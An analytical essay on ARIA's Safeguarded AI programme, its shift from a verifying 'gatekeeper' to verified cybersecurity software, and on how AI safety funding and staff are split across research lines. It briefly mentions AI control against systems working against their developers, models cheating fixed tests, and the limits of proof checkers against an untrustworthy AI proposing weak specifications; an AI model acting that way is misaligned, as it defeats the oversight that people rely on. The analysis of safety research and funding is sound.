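Capucci and Myers each lead a project in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Less than halfway through, its managers decided that their original plan was no longer the best use of the money. They kept the mathematical tools but gave them a different purpose. Any funder who doubts that guarantees will reach general AI faces a similar choice.

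### The plan for a gatekeeper

Dalrymple was the programme's first director. According to Ammann, Dalrymple's 2024 thesis was that ARIA would show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. These demonstrations would help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

Suppose a grid operator wants AI to balance electricity supply and demand. With a gatekeeper, engineers would first agree on a world model of the grid and a specification, such as an upper limit on the chance of a blackout. The AI would then have to supply a proof with each plan, and the operator would receive only plans whose proofs passed a check. Without a gatekeeper, the operator could ask a general-purpose chatbot for a plan and hope that it is safe. On Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, ARIA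 compared the guarantees it wanted with those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

The work had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would build the modelling languages and proof tools, a new non-profit would train AI to use them, and other teams would apply the results in areas such as energy and clinical trials. ARIA planned to give the non-profit a single grant of £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget.

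### What ARIA cancelled

Applications for the £18 million were due on 1 October 2025. In an interview that ARIA published that November, Dalrymple said he had come to think he would probably select nobody. He expected many of the capabilities he had planned to fund to "come online soon by default". He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling.

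ARIA then dropped its second round of application grants and turned to cybersecurity, though teams from the first round could finish their projects. Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director and published a second thesis in May 2026.

She also renumbered the technical areas (TAs), so "TA2" means machine learning in a document from 2025 and applications in one from late 2026. The budgets in the table come from ARIA's calls for proposals. ARIA offered £1 million to help up to five teams prepare bids for the £18 million grant (ARIA, 2025). It also offered £14.2 million for proof infrastructure and user interfaces (ARIA, 2025). Both figures for the original application grants come from ARIA (2024).

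| Work | Old label | New label | Advertised budget | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, infrastructure, interfaces and social questions | TA1 | TA1 | £17.6 million, plus theory grants | Continues, with £18 million more |
| Machine learning: preparing bids | TA2 | None | £1 million | Funded |
| Machine learning: main grant | TA2 | None | £18 million | Cancelled, money moved to TA1 |
| Applications: first round | TA3 | TA2 | £5.4 million | Allowed to finish |
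| Applications: second round | TA3 | None | £8.4 million | Cancelled |
| Cybersecurity | None | TA2 | £20 million | Eight projects, £22 million |

These figures are advertised budgets, not actual spending. They add up to £64 million, leaving out the cancelled second round and the theory grants and counting the £18 million once. That is already more than the programme's £59 million, so either ARIA spent less than it advertised on some parts, or the budgets overlap.

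### Too late, and too few takers

Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. This made it less useful to pay a team to train AI for the programme and left less time to have an effect. He favoured software partly because researchers find out sooner whether something works.

Faster progress undermined the gatekeeper too. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of giving customers access to powerful AI than an ordinary chat service. That plan relied on the possibility that companies would hold back their riskiest models. Ammann writes that events falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use AI can serve both helpful and harmful purposes.)

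ARIA's other reason is political. Ammann thinks a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, though her thesis doesn't explain why.

These reasons correspond to two failures in the earlier table, tools that arrive too late and developers who don't adopt them. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning grant before the work began, so nobody learned whether an AI trained for the purpose could produce useful plans with proofs attached. ARIA also did not find that the mathematics was impossible, so the case is weak evidence about whether guarantees can ever reach general AI.

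The programme's new aim is societal resilience, meaning that the systems people depend on should withstand attacks and failures. This aim fits the reasons for the change fairly well, because a power company can install verified software without waiting for an international agreement, and the software is useful even if powerful AI has already arrived.

### What the money buys now

The theory teams are looking for a common mathematical language for models that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. Ammann compares this aim to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis for SQL. Other teams are designing a store for models and proofs that would save a theorem only after a checker had accepted its proof. It would also let many AI agents work on separate copies at once. A third group is working on ways for people to question the specifications, since an AI's proof can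 be valid even when the specification is wrong.

Dalrymple had in mind a verified firewall for the first demonstration, to protect connections between infrastructure sites over the open internet. He based the idea on HACMS, the DARPA programme that protected the Little Bird helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive.

In the May 2026 call for proposals, Ammann invited wider ideas. The call offered three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 to £3.5 million each to build and verify security-critical software, and an independent "red team" £2 to £3 million. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for a week, and the blue team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing its next target.

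A project starting in September 2026 has time for about eight cycles before it must end in November 2027. Ammann expects a typical team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over eight cycles, that could reach £1.6 million, about half of a £3 million grant. ARIA is betting that AI can do much of the work that once made proofs expensive.

Some evidence supports this. On a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, off-the-shelf language models produced verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, compared with 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026), a letter inviting applications, reports that a team used general-purpose AI to translate the compression library zlib into Lean, and also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the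 original.

Both examples start from an unusually clear idea of what the code should do. Ammann acknowledges in the letter that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

Her estimate of the possible benefit is much less convincing. The call values a robust solution to cyber defence at a trillion pounds a year or more. It starts from an estimate that cyberattacks cost several trillion pounds a year and attributes 30 to 40 per cent of this to attacks that don't rely on phishing, other deception or compromised suppliers. It cites the Verizon and Mandiant reports for these percentages, but those reports give shares of breaches, not of costs. The trillion pounds is also the value of solving the whole problem everywhere, and a few verified components would solve only a small part of it.

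### Three routes to impact

Ammann's thesis describes direct, ecosystem and discursive impact.

Direct impact would come from the verified software itself. If a blue team built a better firewall for water companies, the companies could compare it with the one they already had.

Ecosystem impact would come from other people using the tools. By default, ARIA requires open-source or permissive licences for tooling work, so a start-up could use the modelling language to verify a medical device without asking ARIA.

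Dalrymple also hopes AI companies will use the tools to train their models. A proof checker is harder to cheat than a fixed set of tests. Training with one could make AI better at verification, but it might also make general-purpose models more capable, a risk that belongs in the harm term, h.

Discursive impact means changing what engineers, regulators and AI safety researchers believe is possible. This route is closest to the original plan, which also relied on demonstrations to persuade people, but Ammann no longer expects demonstrations to produce a timely agreement on gatekeepers.

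Ammann says the programme will have succeeded in the narrow sense if, by the end of 2027, it has produced "credible proof points", meaning applications to systems that matter and a toolkit that made them possible. The call for proposals sets a harder standard, describing adoption by infrastructure operators and similar users as the "ultimate test of success". A firewall that survived every red-team attack but that no water company installed would meet only the narrower standard.

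A reviewer at the end of 2027 could judge direct impact fairly well, but would have little evidence on the other two. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme finishes. She may well be right, since earlier verification tools took a long time to reach users. But disappointing results in 2027 then wouldn't disprove her case, so ARIA should decide beforehand what level of outside use by, say, 2030 would count as failure.

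### Projects and results so far

In August 2026 Ammann listed 22 theory projects, of which 15 were still active. Together they are supposed to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. Published results from researchers in this group include Capucci and Myers's theoretical paper on Lyapunov functions.

The first application round funded nine teams, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Another project, SAILS, deals with pharmaceutical supply chains. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chain processes and identified promising uses for AI. They are now working with industrial partners to build and test products. This preparation is sensible, but there is no evidence here yet that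 patients have received drugs sooner or paid less for them.

By late November 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones and other devices. Even a project that started on 1 September, the earliest possible date, would have finished only one eight-week cycle by then. That is too early to judge whether the components work or whether anyone wants them.

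Another round of applications closed on 31 October. Ammann planned to notify applicants on 30 November and warned that ARIA might make no awards in a given round. On 24 November, ARIA's *Funding* page still listed the call as open, with rolling applications.

### Did the fallback work?

A supporter of the fallback claim could say that events have confirmed it. Dalrymple and colleagues named cybersecurity as a plausible partial success in 2024, before ARIA changed course, so nobody invented this use afterwards to rescue the programme. The existing tooling teams also kept their contracts, funding and objectives, which would have been difficult if their work had been useful only for a gatekeeper.

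The change is good evidence that ARIA could redirect the research, but weak evidence that the results are worth their cost. Dalrymple and Ammann had both argued for the fallback before they helped put it into practice. They were also choosing how to spend money already set aside for mathematical approaches to safety, and ARIA's published reasons don't compare the new plan with interpretability or governance research. A utility buying the verified software with its own money would be much stronger evidence that the results are worth their cost.

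A critic could reply that ARIA abandoned the programme's safety case but kept its name. In April 2025 the programme's page described its aim as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". The programme, which Ammann now directs, currently aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems. A gatekeeper would have limited what a powerful AI could do, whereas a verified firewall protects only what is behind it, so the AI can still do harm elsewhere.

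The critic is mostly right about the change of aim, but calling the new aim "general software" is too dismissive. The call for proposals lists the software that runs AI models as a possible target, and at least one of the eight projects is about containing AI agents. Even a firewall for a water company reduces AI risk if it stops an AI-assisted attack. Ammann also hopes to apply the tools later to energy, transport and medical devices, which would bring back some of the original work on physical systems.

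ARIA has largely lost its plan for keeping powerful AI safe when developers don't want to restrict it. The new approach also depends on AI systems that mostly do what people ask. Ammann lists as an open question whether ARIA should assume that leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". A proof checker can't make an untrustworthy AI do useful work, or detect when the AI suggests a weak specification.

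A funder considering the new aim could ask, as Dalrymple did about the machine-learning grant, whether somebody else would soon do the work anyway. That is less likely for the software that water and power companies use than for the popular open-source libraries that Anthropic has already begun to verify.

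## Measuring what the field spends on each line of research

To judge whether a line of research would go ahead without its support, a funder needs to know how much money and labour that research already gets. AI safety has no shared record of spending, so anyone comparing provable safety with interpretability, oversight and governance has to piece the figures together from funders' announcements, grant databases and lists of organisations. The results conflict badly. In one tally of grants, provable safety has received about 70 times as much money as interpretability, yet one count of staff lists only one person working on it.

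### Money that doesn't add up

Totals for AI safety funding often mix pledges, grants, government programmes, investments and companies' spending on their own research. Some of these overlap, and others aren't comparable.

Pledges can cover much more than safety. In March 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reported a pledge from the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes it as at least $1 billion over the next year for life sciences, jobs, "AI resilience" and programmes not yet announced. *Resilience in the age of AI* (Zaremba) reports that the Foundation announced $100 million of life sciences grants that April. The Foundation's resilience work covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. A public estimate from August puts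 its AI safety giving for 2026 at $250 million, but that is largely a guess.

Grant figures are more reliable, but funders and recipients both announce them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Adding that $30 million to the funders' totals would count much of it twice.

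Government programmes can also include company money. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million for some 60 projects, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. About a fifth of it, £5.6 million, comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the contribution as $7.5 million, roughly the same sum in dollars.

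Investors have put about $268 million into five AI safety and security start-ups, including $50 million into the interpretability company Goodfire. They expect a return, so this money doesn't belong in a total of grants. AI companies' own safety research is probably a large part of what the field spends, but the companies rarely say what it costs, so the best available substitute is a rough count of their staff.

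### The largest funder's figures

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The August estimate puts Coefficient's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) supports the 2026 figure but gives $351 million for 2025. The $400 million comes from adding up public grants in two of Coefficient's funds. The $351 million covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations), and Coefficient's description of it doesn't mention policy work.

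The sums for technical research alone are much smaller. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. The public grants database listed only about $28 million for 2024. A careful reader could therefore put Coefficient's 2024 safety spending at $28 million, $46 million or, using its own figure for the wider category, $168 million.

All these figures are commitments, which recipients may spend over several years. Coefficient's recent grants, for example, include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Forecasts go out of date quickly. In March 2026 Coefficient warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

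Longview Philanthropy gave an estimated $60 million in 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $35 million, Macroscopic Ventures $30 million, Schmidt Sciences $10 million and Manifund $6 million. Coefficient's estimated $351 million was 71 per cent of the six funders' combined $492 million.

A similar sum for 2026, including newcomers such as the OpenAI Foundation, comes to about $1.78 billion. That figure is much less reliable. Longview's $350 million, for example, is double the growth in its published total over the first half of the year. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, also suspects that the field's main donors have much of their wealth invested in AI. If AI companies lost most of their value, some of the expected grants might never be made.

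### Whether the grants go to formal work

Few funders sort their grants by line of research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated $34 million in 2025, including about $29 million for AI, but that figure doesn't separate spending on proofs from spending on policy.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) is a better guide to priorities. It offered about $40 million for technical research and listed 21 areas, none of which was formal verification. Seven were about making models more transparent, and ten were about attacking models or studying how they might misbehave, including some work on oversight. Governance had a separate call.

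The closest match is a pair of research areas under the heading "Trust from first principles". Open Philanthropy introduces them by observing that people trust nuclear power plants and rockets because of validated theories, and ARIA made a similar comparison when it described the guarantees it wanted. One area is about using a model's internal activity to estimate how often it will do something rare and bad, and the other is about why models generalise as they do. But neither involves a specification or a proof that a system meets one.

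A team working on guaranteed safe AI could have applied under "New moonshots for aligning superintelligence", but the funder set a high bar for that area and encouraged applicants who could apply under another area to do so. The team could also have proposed work outside the listed areas, which would have had lower priority.

Open Philanthropy said the list favoured areas its evaluators knew and wasn't a ranking of importance. The omission of formal methods is therefore good evidence that they were unlikely to get much of this $40 million, but weak evidence that anyone had assessed them and judged them unpromising.

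### One person or a hundred

Staff counts use full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people working half-time count as one. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has 604 FTE in technical work and about 500 in non-technical work. Its author looked at each organisation's team page, research and LinkedIn, then made what they called an "intuitive guess".

The analysis puts each organisation in one category. ARIA is the only organisation under "Provably safe AI", with one person. That count leaves out the mathematicians and programmers whom ARIA pays at universities and companies. The analysis also puts Max Tegmark's research group under interpretability, although Tegmark co-wrote the 2023 paper on provably safe systems. It counts all 40 safety researchers it attributes to Anthropic as interpretability staff.

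Another list from 2025 counts people by research agenda instead. It puts guaranteed safe AI at 10 to 100 FTE, compared with 100 to 200 for reverse engineering neural networks and 50 to 100 for sparse coding, which breaks a network's activity into recognisable concepts. These ranges are wide, and one person can be counted under several agendas. But an agenda can include people whose employer mostly does something else, so this list is probably more accurate for provable safety.

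The first count is probably too low. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 listed. Another noticed that the author kept revising past figures upwards and suggested that the true current total could be 50 to 100 per cent higher than the count. That would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical staff.

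### Why interpretability looks almost unfunded

The grant tally at the start of this section comes from a 2026 dataset of events in AI safety since 2005. The dataset lists 79 grants and programmes worth about $764 million. Of that, ARIA accounts for $74 million and interpretability for about $1 million.

The ARIA figure is the whole £59 million budget of Safeguarded AI, including money ARIA hasn't yet spent, converted at $1.25 to the pound. It comes to roughly $22 million a year over the programme's life of about 3.4 years.

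The interpretability figure is far too low as a measure of spending, mainly because AI companies do much of this research themselves. If each of the 40 Anthropic researchers cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, that team alone would cost $40 million a year. (The $1 million is an assumption, but Coefficient reports that some people it tries to hire could earn millions a year at AI companies.)

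The figure probably misses most philanthropic money for interpretability too. Some large grants are for technical safety in general, so they don't fit under any one line of research in the dataset. If Open Philanthropy had divided its $40 million evenly among the 21 areas, the seven on transparency would have received about $13 million. Even a much smaller share would have exceeded the dataset's total.

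The table gives the best figures for the four lines of research. Oversight here includes AI control, which is research on ways to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers.

| Line of research | FTE by organisation | FTE by agenda | Money that can be traced | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable safety | 1 | 10–100 | About $22 million a year from ARIA | Grants from other funders |
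| Interpretability | 122 | 384–934, with some people counted repeatedly | About $1 million in grants, plus $50 million invested in Goodfire | AI companies' own spending |
| Oversight and control | 15 | 18–180 | Over $70 million to Redwood Research, over two years | Most company teams, and research on AI debate |
| Governance | 489 | No figure | $18.4 million in grants in 2023 | Government salaries and recent grants |

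The interpretability band combines 14 agendas. The count of oversight organisations covers only three small specialist groups, because the analysis puts most oversight research in a miscellaneous category. About 85 of the governance staff work for public bodies in Britain, the EU and the United States, so philanthropic totals exclude their salaries.

The money column is unsuitable for ranking the four lines of research. The staff columns are better, and in both of them the figure for interpretability is several times larger than the figure for provable safety.

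### Resolution and the edge of the field

Measuring spending on provable safety also requires deciding which research counts. The most expensive borderline case is Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 under Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving gave it $160 million, the funder's largest AI safety grant. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the purpose as putting rigorous alignment research on a more even footing with the leading AI companies.

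Resolution aims to prove asymptotic guarantees about methods of training AI. Such a theorem shows that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. It need not specify how large, whereas the water tank's shield came with exact limits.

Resolution plans to prove such theorems under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks, and then make real training resemble those assumptions as closely as possible, even if they never strictly hold. It therefore seeks mathematical guarantees without the world model that guaranteed safe AI requires. It also plans a lot of experimental work.

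Its staff are just as hard to classify. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported in August 2026 that Resolution was approaching 30 staff and had merged with Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. The 2025 count by organisation listed eight people at Timaeus, all under interpretability. If Resolution is classed as provable safety, the merger moves those people into that category, even though their research may not have changed.

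Smaller cases include LawZero, whose safety argument for Scientist AI is only partly proved. Coefficient also gave an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Some might work on proofs about AI systems, and others might use mathematics to study how neural networks learn.

### The share under two definitions

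A narrow definition includes only guaranteed safe AI, which in the funding data means ARIA's Safeguarded AI. A wide definition also includes LawZero, Resolution and Tsimerman's institute. LawZero's initial $30 million is counted in 2025, and the $10 million it added later is counted in 2026.

The money totals are the philanthropic sums above plus ARIA's $22 million a year. The staff count uses the range of 10 to 100 people for guaranteed safe AI instead of the one person at ARIA. The wide version adds the ranges for Scientist AI (1 to 10) and asymptotic guarantees (5 to 10), on the assumption that the total already includes those people.

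| Measure | Total | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, 2025 | $514 million | $22 million (4%) | $52 million (10%) |
| Money, 2026, expected | $1.8 billion | $22 million (1%) | $202 million (11%) |
| Technical staff, 2025 | 613–703 FTE | 10–100 FTE (2–14%) | 16–120 FTE (3–17%) |

The 2026 share of money is nine times larger under the wide definition than under the narrow one. The grant to Resolution makes up nearly four-fifths of the wide figure, and without it the share would be about 2 per cent. The narrow share falls between the two years because the calculation holds ARIA's spending constant while other funding grew. For staff, the definition matters less than the uncertainty about how many people work on guaranteed safe AI.

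These figures omit grants from Coefficient, Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which have supported some work on guaranteed safe AI but for which no total is available. If 2 per cent of Coefficient's 2025 funding went to such work, the narrow share for that year would rise from 4 to nearly 6 per cent.

Including company spending, by contrast, would lower the narrow share to between 3 and 4 per cent. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. At a cost of $1 million to $3 million each, they would add $85 million to $255 million to the total.

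The choice of total can matter even more. The 2025 figure includes fieldbuilding and some governance work, so it is too broad for comparing technical research alone. If the total is only ARIA's $22 million plus Coefficient's $157 million of technical grants, ARIA's share is 12 per cent. An advocate could truthfully put provable safety's share of AI safety money at 1 per cent and a critic at 12, so a funder should ask what each of them counted before concluding that the field is short of money.

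## Judging whether the work is neglected

The argument for giving the next grant to a field with 1 per cent of the money relies on diminishing returns, and the small share alone doesn't make that field the best choice. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, compares problems by scale, neglectedness, solvability and personal fit. It explains neglectedness using the example of fruit picking, where people take the low-hanging fruit first, so latecomers have to work harder for each piece.

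### What a tenth of the money implies

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4*, of a series on research priorities, turns this into a formula. In a field with many unrelated problems, he predicts that the benefits B grow with the logarithm of the resources R:

$$B = k \ln R + \text{constant}, \qquad \frac{dB}{dR} = \frac{k}{R}$$

The next pound is worth k divided by current spending, where k measures how valuable progress in the field is. Suppose two fields have the same k, but one receives £10 million a year and the other £100 million. Another £1 million adds about 0.095k in the smaller field and 0.010k in the larger one, so it does nearly ten times as much good in the smaller field.

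Cotton-Barratt supports the rule with data from areas such as drug approvals and past research progress. Strictly, R is everything invested so far, not one year's spending. That makes formal verification look less neglected, because researchers have worked on it since the 1960s. The rule also suits a collection of byproducts better than one large guarantee, because each verified component is useful alone but a large proof guarantees nothing until it is finished.

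The tenfold advantage depends on how fast returns fall as funding grows. If the next pound is worth k/R^η, where R is the field's current funding, then logarithmic returns correspond to an η of 1. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that Open Philanthropy tends to default to logarithmic returns, but used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. With an η of 0.375, the next pound does about 2.4 times as much good in a field with a tenth of the funding.

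The value of k can also differ between fields, which is one reason diminishing returns don't guarantee that the smaller field is the better choice, as *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues. A funder can estimate k by asking how much of the problem doubling the field's resources would solve, which is how *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines solvability. If doubling would solve 10 per cent of the problem in the large field but only 1 per cent of an equally serious problem in the small one, the small field's advantage disappears.

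### Hard problems and informed rejections

The field of provable safety may be small because its problems are hard, or because informed people looked at it and chose other work. In the second case, its small size is evidence against it, and a funder should find out whether those people's reasons still hold.

Cost was an important reason for the neglect, but that reason has weakened. Inc. Russia reports that a researcher and her colleagues used an AI tool to verify the protocol of the Signal messaging app in half a day for less than $500. A similar job had previously taken three specialists five months.

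Other reasons still hold. Apple has verified a cryptographic library, but is cautious about updating it because audits take so long. Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, says that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and its tests still found more flaws in the verified code. He sells an alternative to proof, but researchers found similar bugs at the boundaries of verified distributed systems. Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't help people define harm.

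In the discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a defender of formal verification agrees that people should understand why so few developers adopted formal methods, but expects stronger adversaries and better technology to increase adoption soon. If so, investors can see the same opportunity as philanthropists, and many investors already have.

### Who is paying for proofs

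Harmonic, co-founded by Vlad Tenev of the share-trading app Robinhood, has raised $295 million. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports rounds of $75 million in September 2024 and $100 million in July 2025. Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* reports another $120 million round in November 2025. Nvidia joined that round in January 2026, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), so someone adding up the rounds could count it twice.

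Harmonic started with mathematics, then extended its model to C programs and chip designs in October 2026 (CNA, *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*).

Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026 with the stated aim of making AI-written code safe to use, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). It has also translated the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

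Smaller companies have narrower aims:

- &Truth raised $70 million in October 2026 to check code in many programming languages and produce proofs that outsiders can inspect. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, notes that some of the money came from unnamed "AI-safety" leaders.
- Pramaana Labs (2026) announced $27 million in June to turn tax law, clinical protocols and financial regulations into formal rules.
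- Lanyon AI (2026) announced $10.6 million in August for scientific simulations whose code provably matches its specification.
- Theorem, which worked with Anthropic on the 123 open-source libraries, raised $6 million in January 2026 to verify AI-written software.
- Sequent raised $2.2 million in November 2026 to prove that programs obey safety rules that engineers state in plain language. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports that one of its founders, Ramana Kumar, is a former Google DeepMind safety researcher who helped to create the CakeML compiler.

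These seven companies have raised about $610 million, roughly eight times the whole budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Another start-up, Math Inc., used its AI system Gauss to formalise the strong prime number theorem in 2025.

The large AI laboratories don't publish what they spend on proofs, but they clearly spend a lot. In November 2026, an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Amazon pays for verification in its own cloud. The US defence agency DARPA funds AI for mathematics through its expMath programme, in addition to its work on military software.

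Philanthropic funds for AI in mathematics are much smaller. The AI for Math Fund awarded $18 million to 29 projects in 2025. In October 2026, the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic committed $15 million in money and resources to support mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research*, 2026).

In the neglectedness formula, R should include all spending on the same problem, whoever pays. The seven companies raised about $280 million a year over the period, compared with ARIA's $22 million. If all of that money went to the same work as ARIA's, a funder who left it out of R would overestimate the value of the next pound by a factor of about 14.

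That is too pessimistic, because much of the money pays for mathematics and computing. Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026) reports that Harmonic had fewer than 30 staff in January 2026 and still offered its model through a free trial. It could run out of money before anyone buys the product. Still, a single figure for the whole field is misleading, so it helps to look at the parts separately.

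### Which parts companies leave alone

| Part | What companies pay for | What they mostly leave | Case for a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search | General models and specialised provers | Very little | Weak |
| Verified software | Cloud services, chips, cryptocurrency and popular libraries | Controllers at small utilities | Weak without a named public user |
| Specification tools | Rules with paying customers, such as tax law | Ways to tell whether a specification is right | Strong |
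| Models of physical systems | Aerospace and nuclear simulation | Water networks, epidemics and other public systems | Moderate, if data exist |
| Certificates for learned controllers | Little so far | Most of the theory and tools | Moderate, with a long wait |
| Public standards | Standards their own products need | Rules for accepting another organisation's proof | Strong |
| Independent checkers | Checkers for their own use | Rival checkers and maintenance for everyone | Strong, but only for small sums |

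Companies pay for verified software when they would bear the loss from a flaw. In 2021 Charles Cooper accidentally introduced a flaw into the compiler for Vyper, a language for writing financial programs on the Ethereum network. Two years later attackers used the flaw to take more than $60 million from the exchange Curve and other projects. Cooper now runs Sequent, and Curve is its first paying customer. A water company has a weaker incentive, because its customers bear much of the loss from a failure and can't easily switch supplier.

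Even for popular software, less has been verified than it sounds. Kim points out that Anthropic and Theorem proved properties at 239 entry points in those 123 libraries. The proofs relied on a model of how Linux behaves and covered only single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, while most servers and phones use other processors. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for getting people to adopt the verified versions. AI companies may do much of the proving anyway, but they have less reason to persuade a utility to install the verified software.

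**Specification tools** have become more important because proofs have become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but an experiment at Anthropic supports their argument. Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known bugs in open-source programs by writing informal proofs that the code was correct. It found 8 when it had to work out the rules the code should follow, and all 21 when the researchers supplied them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a similar rise for AI code review, from 11 bugs to 20.

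Those results probably overstate the benefit of an ordinary specification. The researchers gave the model the rule that each bug broke, which indicated what kind of mistake to look for. A specification written in advance might contain hundreds of rules and omit the one that a bug breaks.

Pramaana shows that companies will pay for specifications when customers need them. But a company that sells AI-written specifications has less reason to fund an independent test that might find errors in them. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, whose company Proofcraft grew out of the seL4 work, warn that automating specifications could give developers a false sense of security. A funder could pay for a shared collection of correct and subtly wrong specifications and publish how many of the wrong ones each tool catches.

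**Models of physical systems** attract some private money, mostly when the system is an expensive machine. According to the American fusion laboratory DIII-D, cited by CNA, Harmonic's model recreated some of the software that controls the lab's reactor in four hours, from one research paper and a short prompt. Lanyon claims that its code is guaranteed to match its specification. Neither claim establishes that the underlying equations describe the real machine. The main users of better epidemic or water-network models would be public bodies, which rarely have much to spend on new mathematical tools. Better data may help them more than new tools, so a grant should go to a project that already has the data.

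**Certificates for learned controllers**, such as the Lyapunov functions that Ammann wants AI to search for, have few buyers because few grid operators would let a neural network run the grid today. If operators start to allow this, they will need the certificates quickly, but the history of verification suggests that new theory can take decades to become a tool. Philanthropy can fund work with such a long wait, but there may never be demand for it.

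**Public standards** are underfunded because everyone shares the benefit. The Ethereum Foundation's proofs rely on a public specification of RISC-V processors, which a shared task group maintains. Any company that verifies RISC-V code can use it without contributing. Companies do fund some shared work when they need it, and &Truth plans to release its basic libraries as open-source software. But companies have less reason to work out when a regulator or competitor should accept somebody else's proof. Ammann lists this as an open problem, along with checking a proof without seeing a company's confidential code.

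Independent proof checkers may be the cheapest gap to fill. Companies are spending hundreds of millions of dollars on proofs that people can't read, and many of those proofs depend on Lean's small kernel, which a non-profit develops. The non-profit ran the 17-million-line Riemann proof through its checker and declared "full confidence" in it. Several versions of the kernel exist, but a single malicious proof exploited bugs in two of them in July. Another checker by a different team would be a modest project and would help everyone who uses Lean.

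Funding could also fill the gap quickly. Under the logarithmic rule, if total spending on independent checkers were £1 million a year, the average pound of a £9 million grant would achieve about a quarter as much as the first. A large funder might therefore give this work the highest priority and still spend most of its money elsewhere.

### How cheap proofs raise the value of specifications

Commercial progress can draw funding away from one part of a field, as it did when ARIA moved £18 million from specialised machine learning to tools that general-purpose AI could use.

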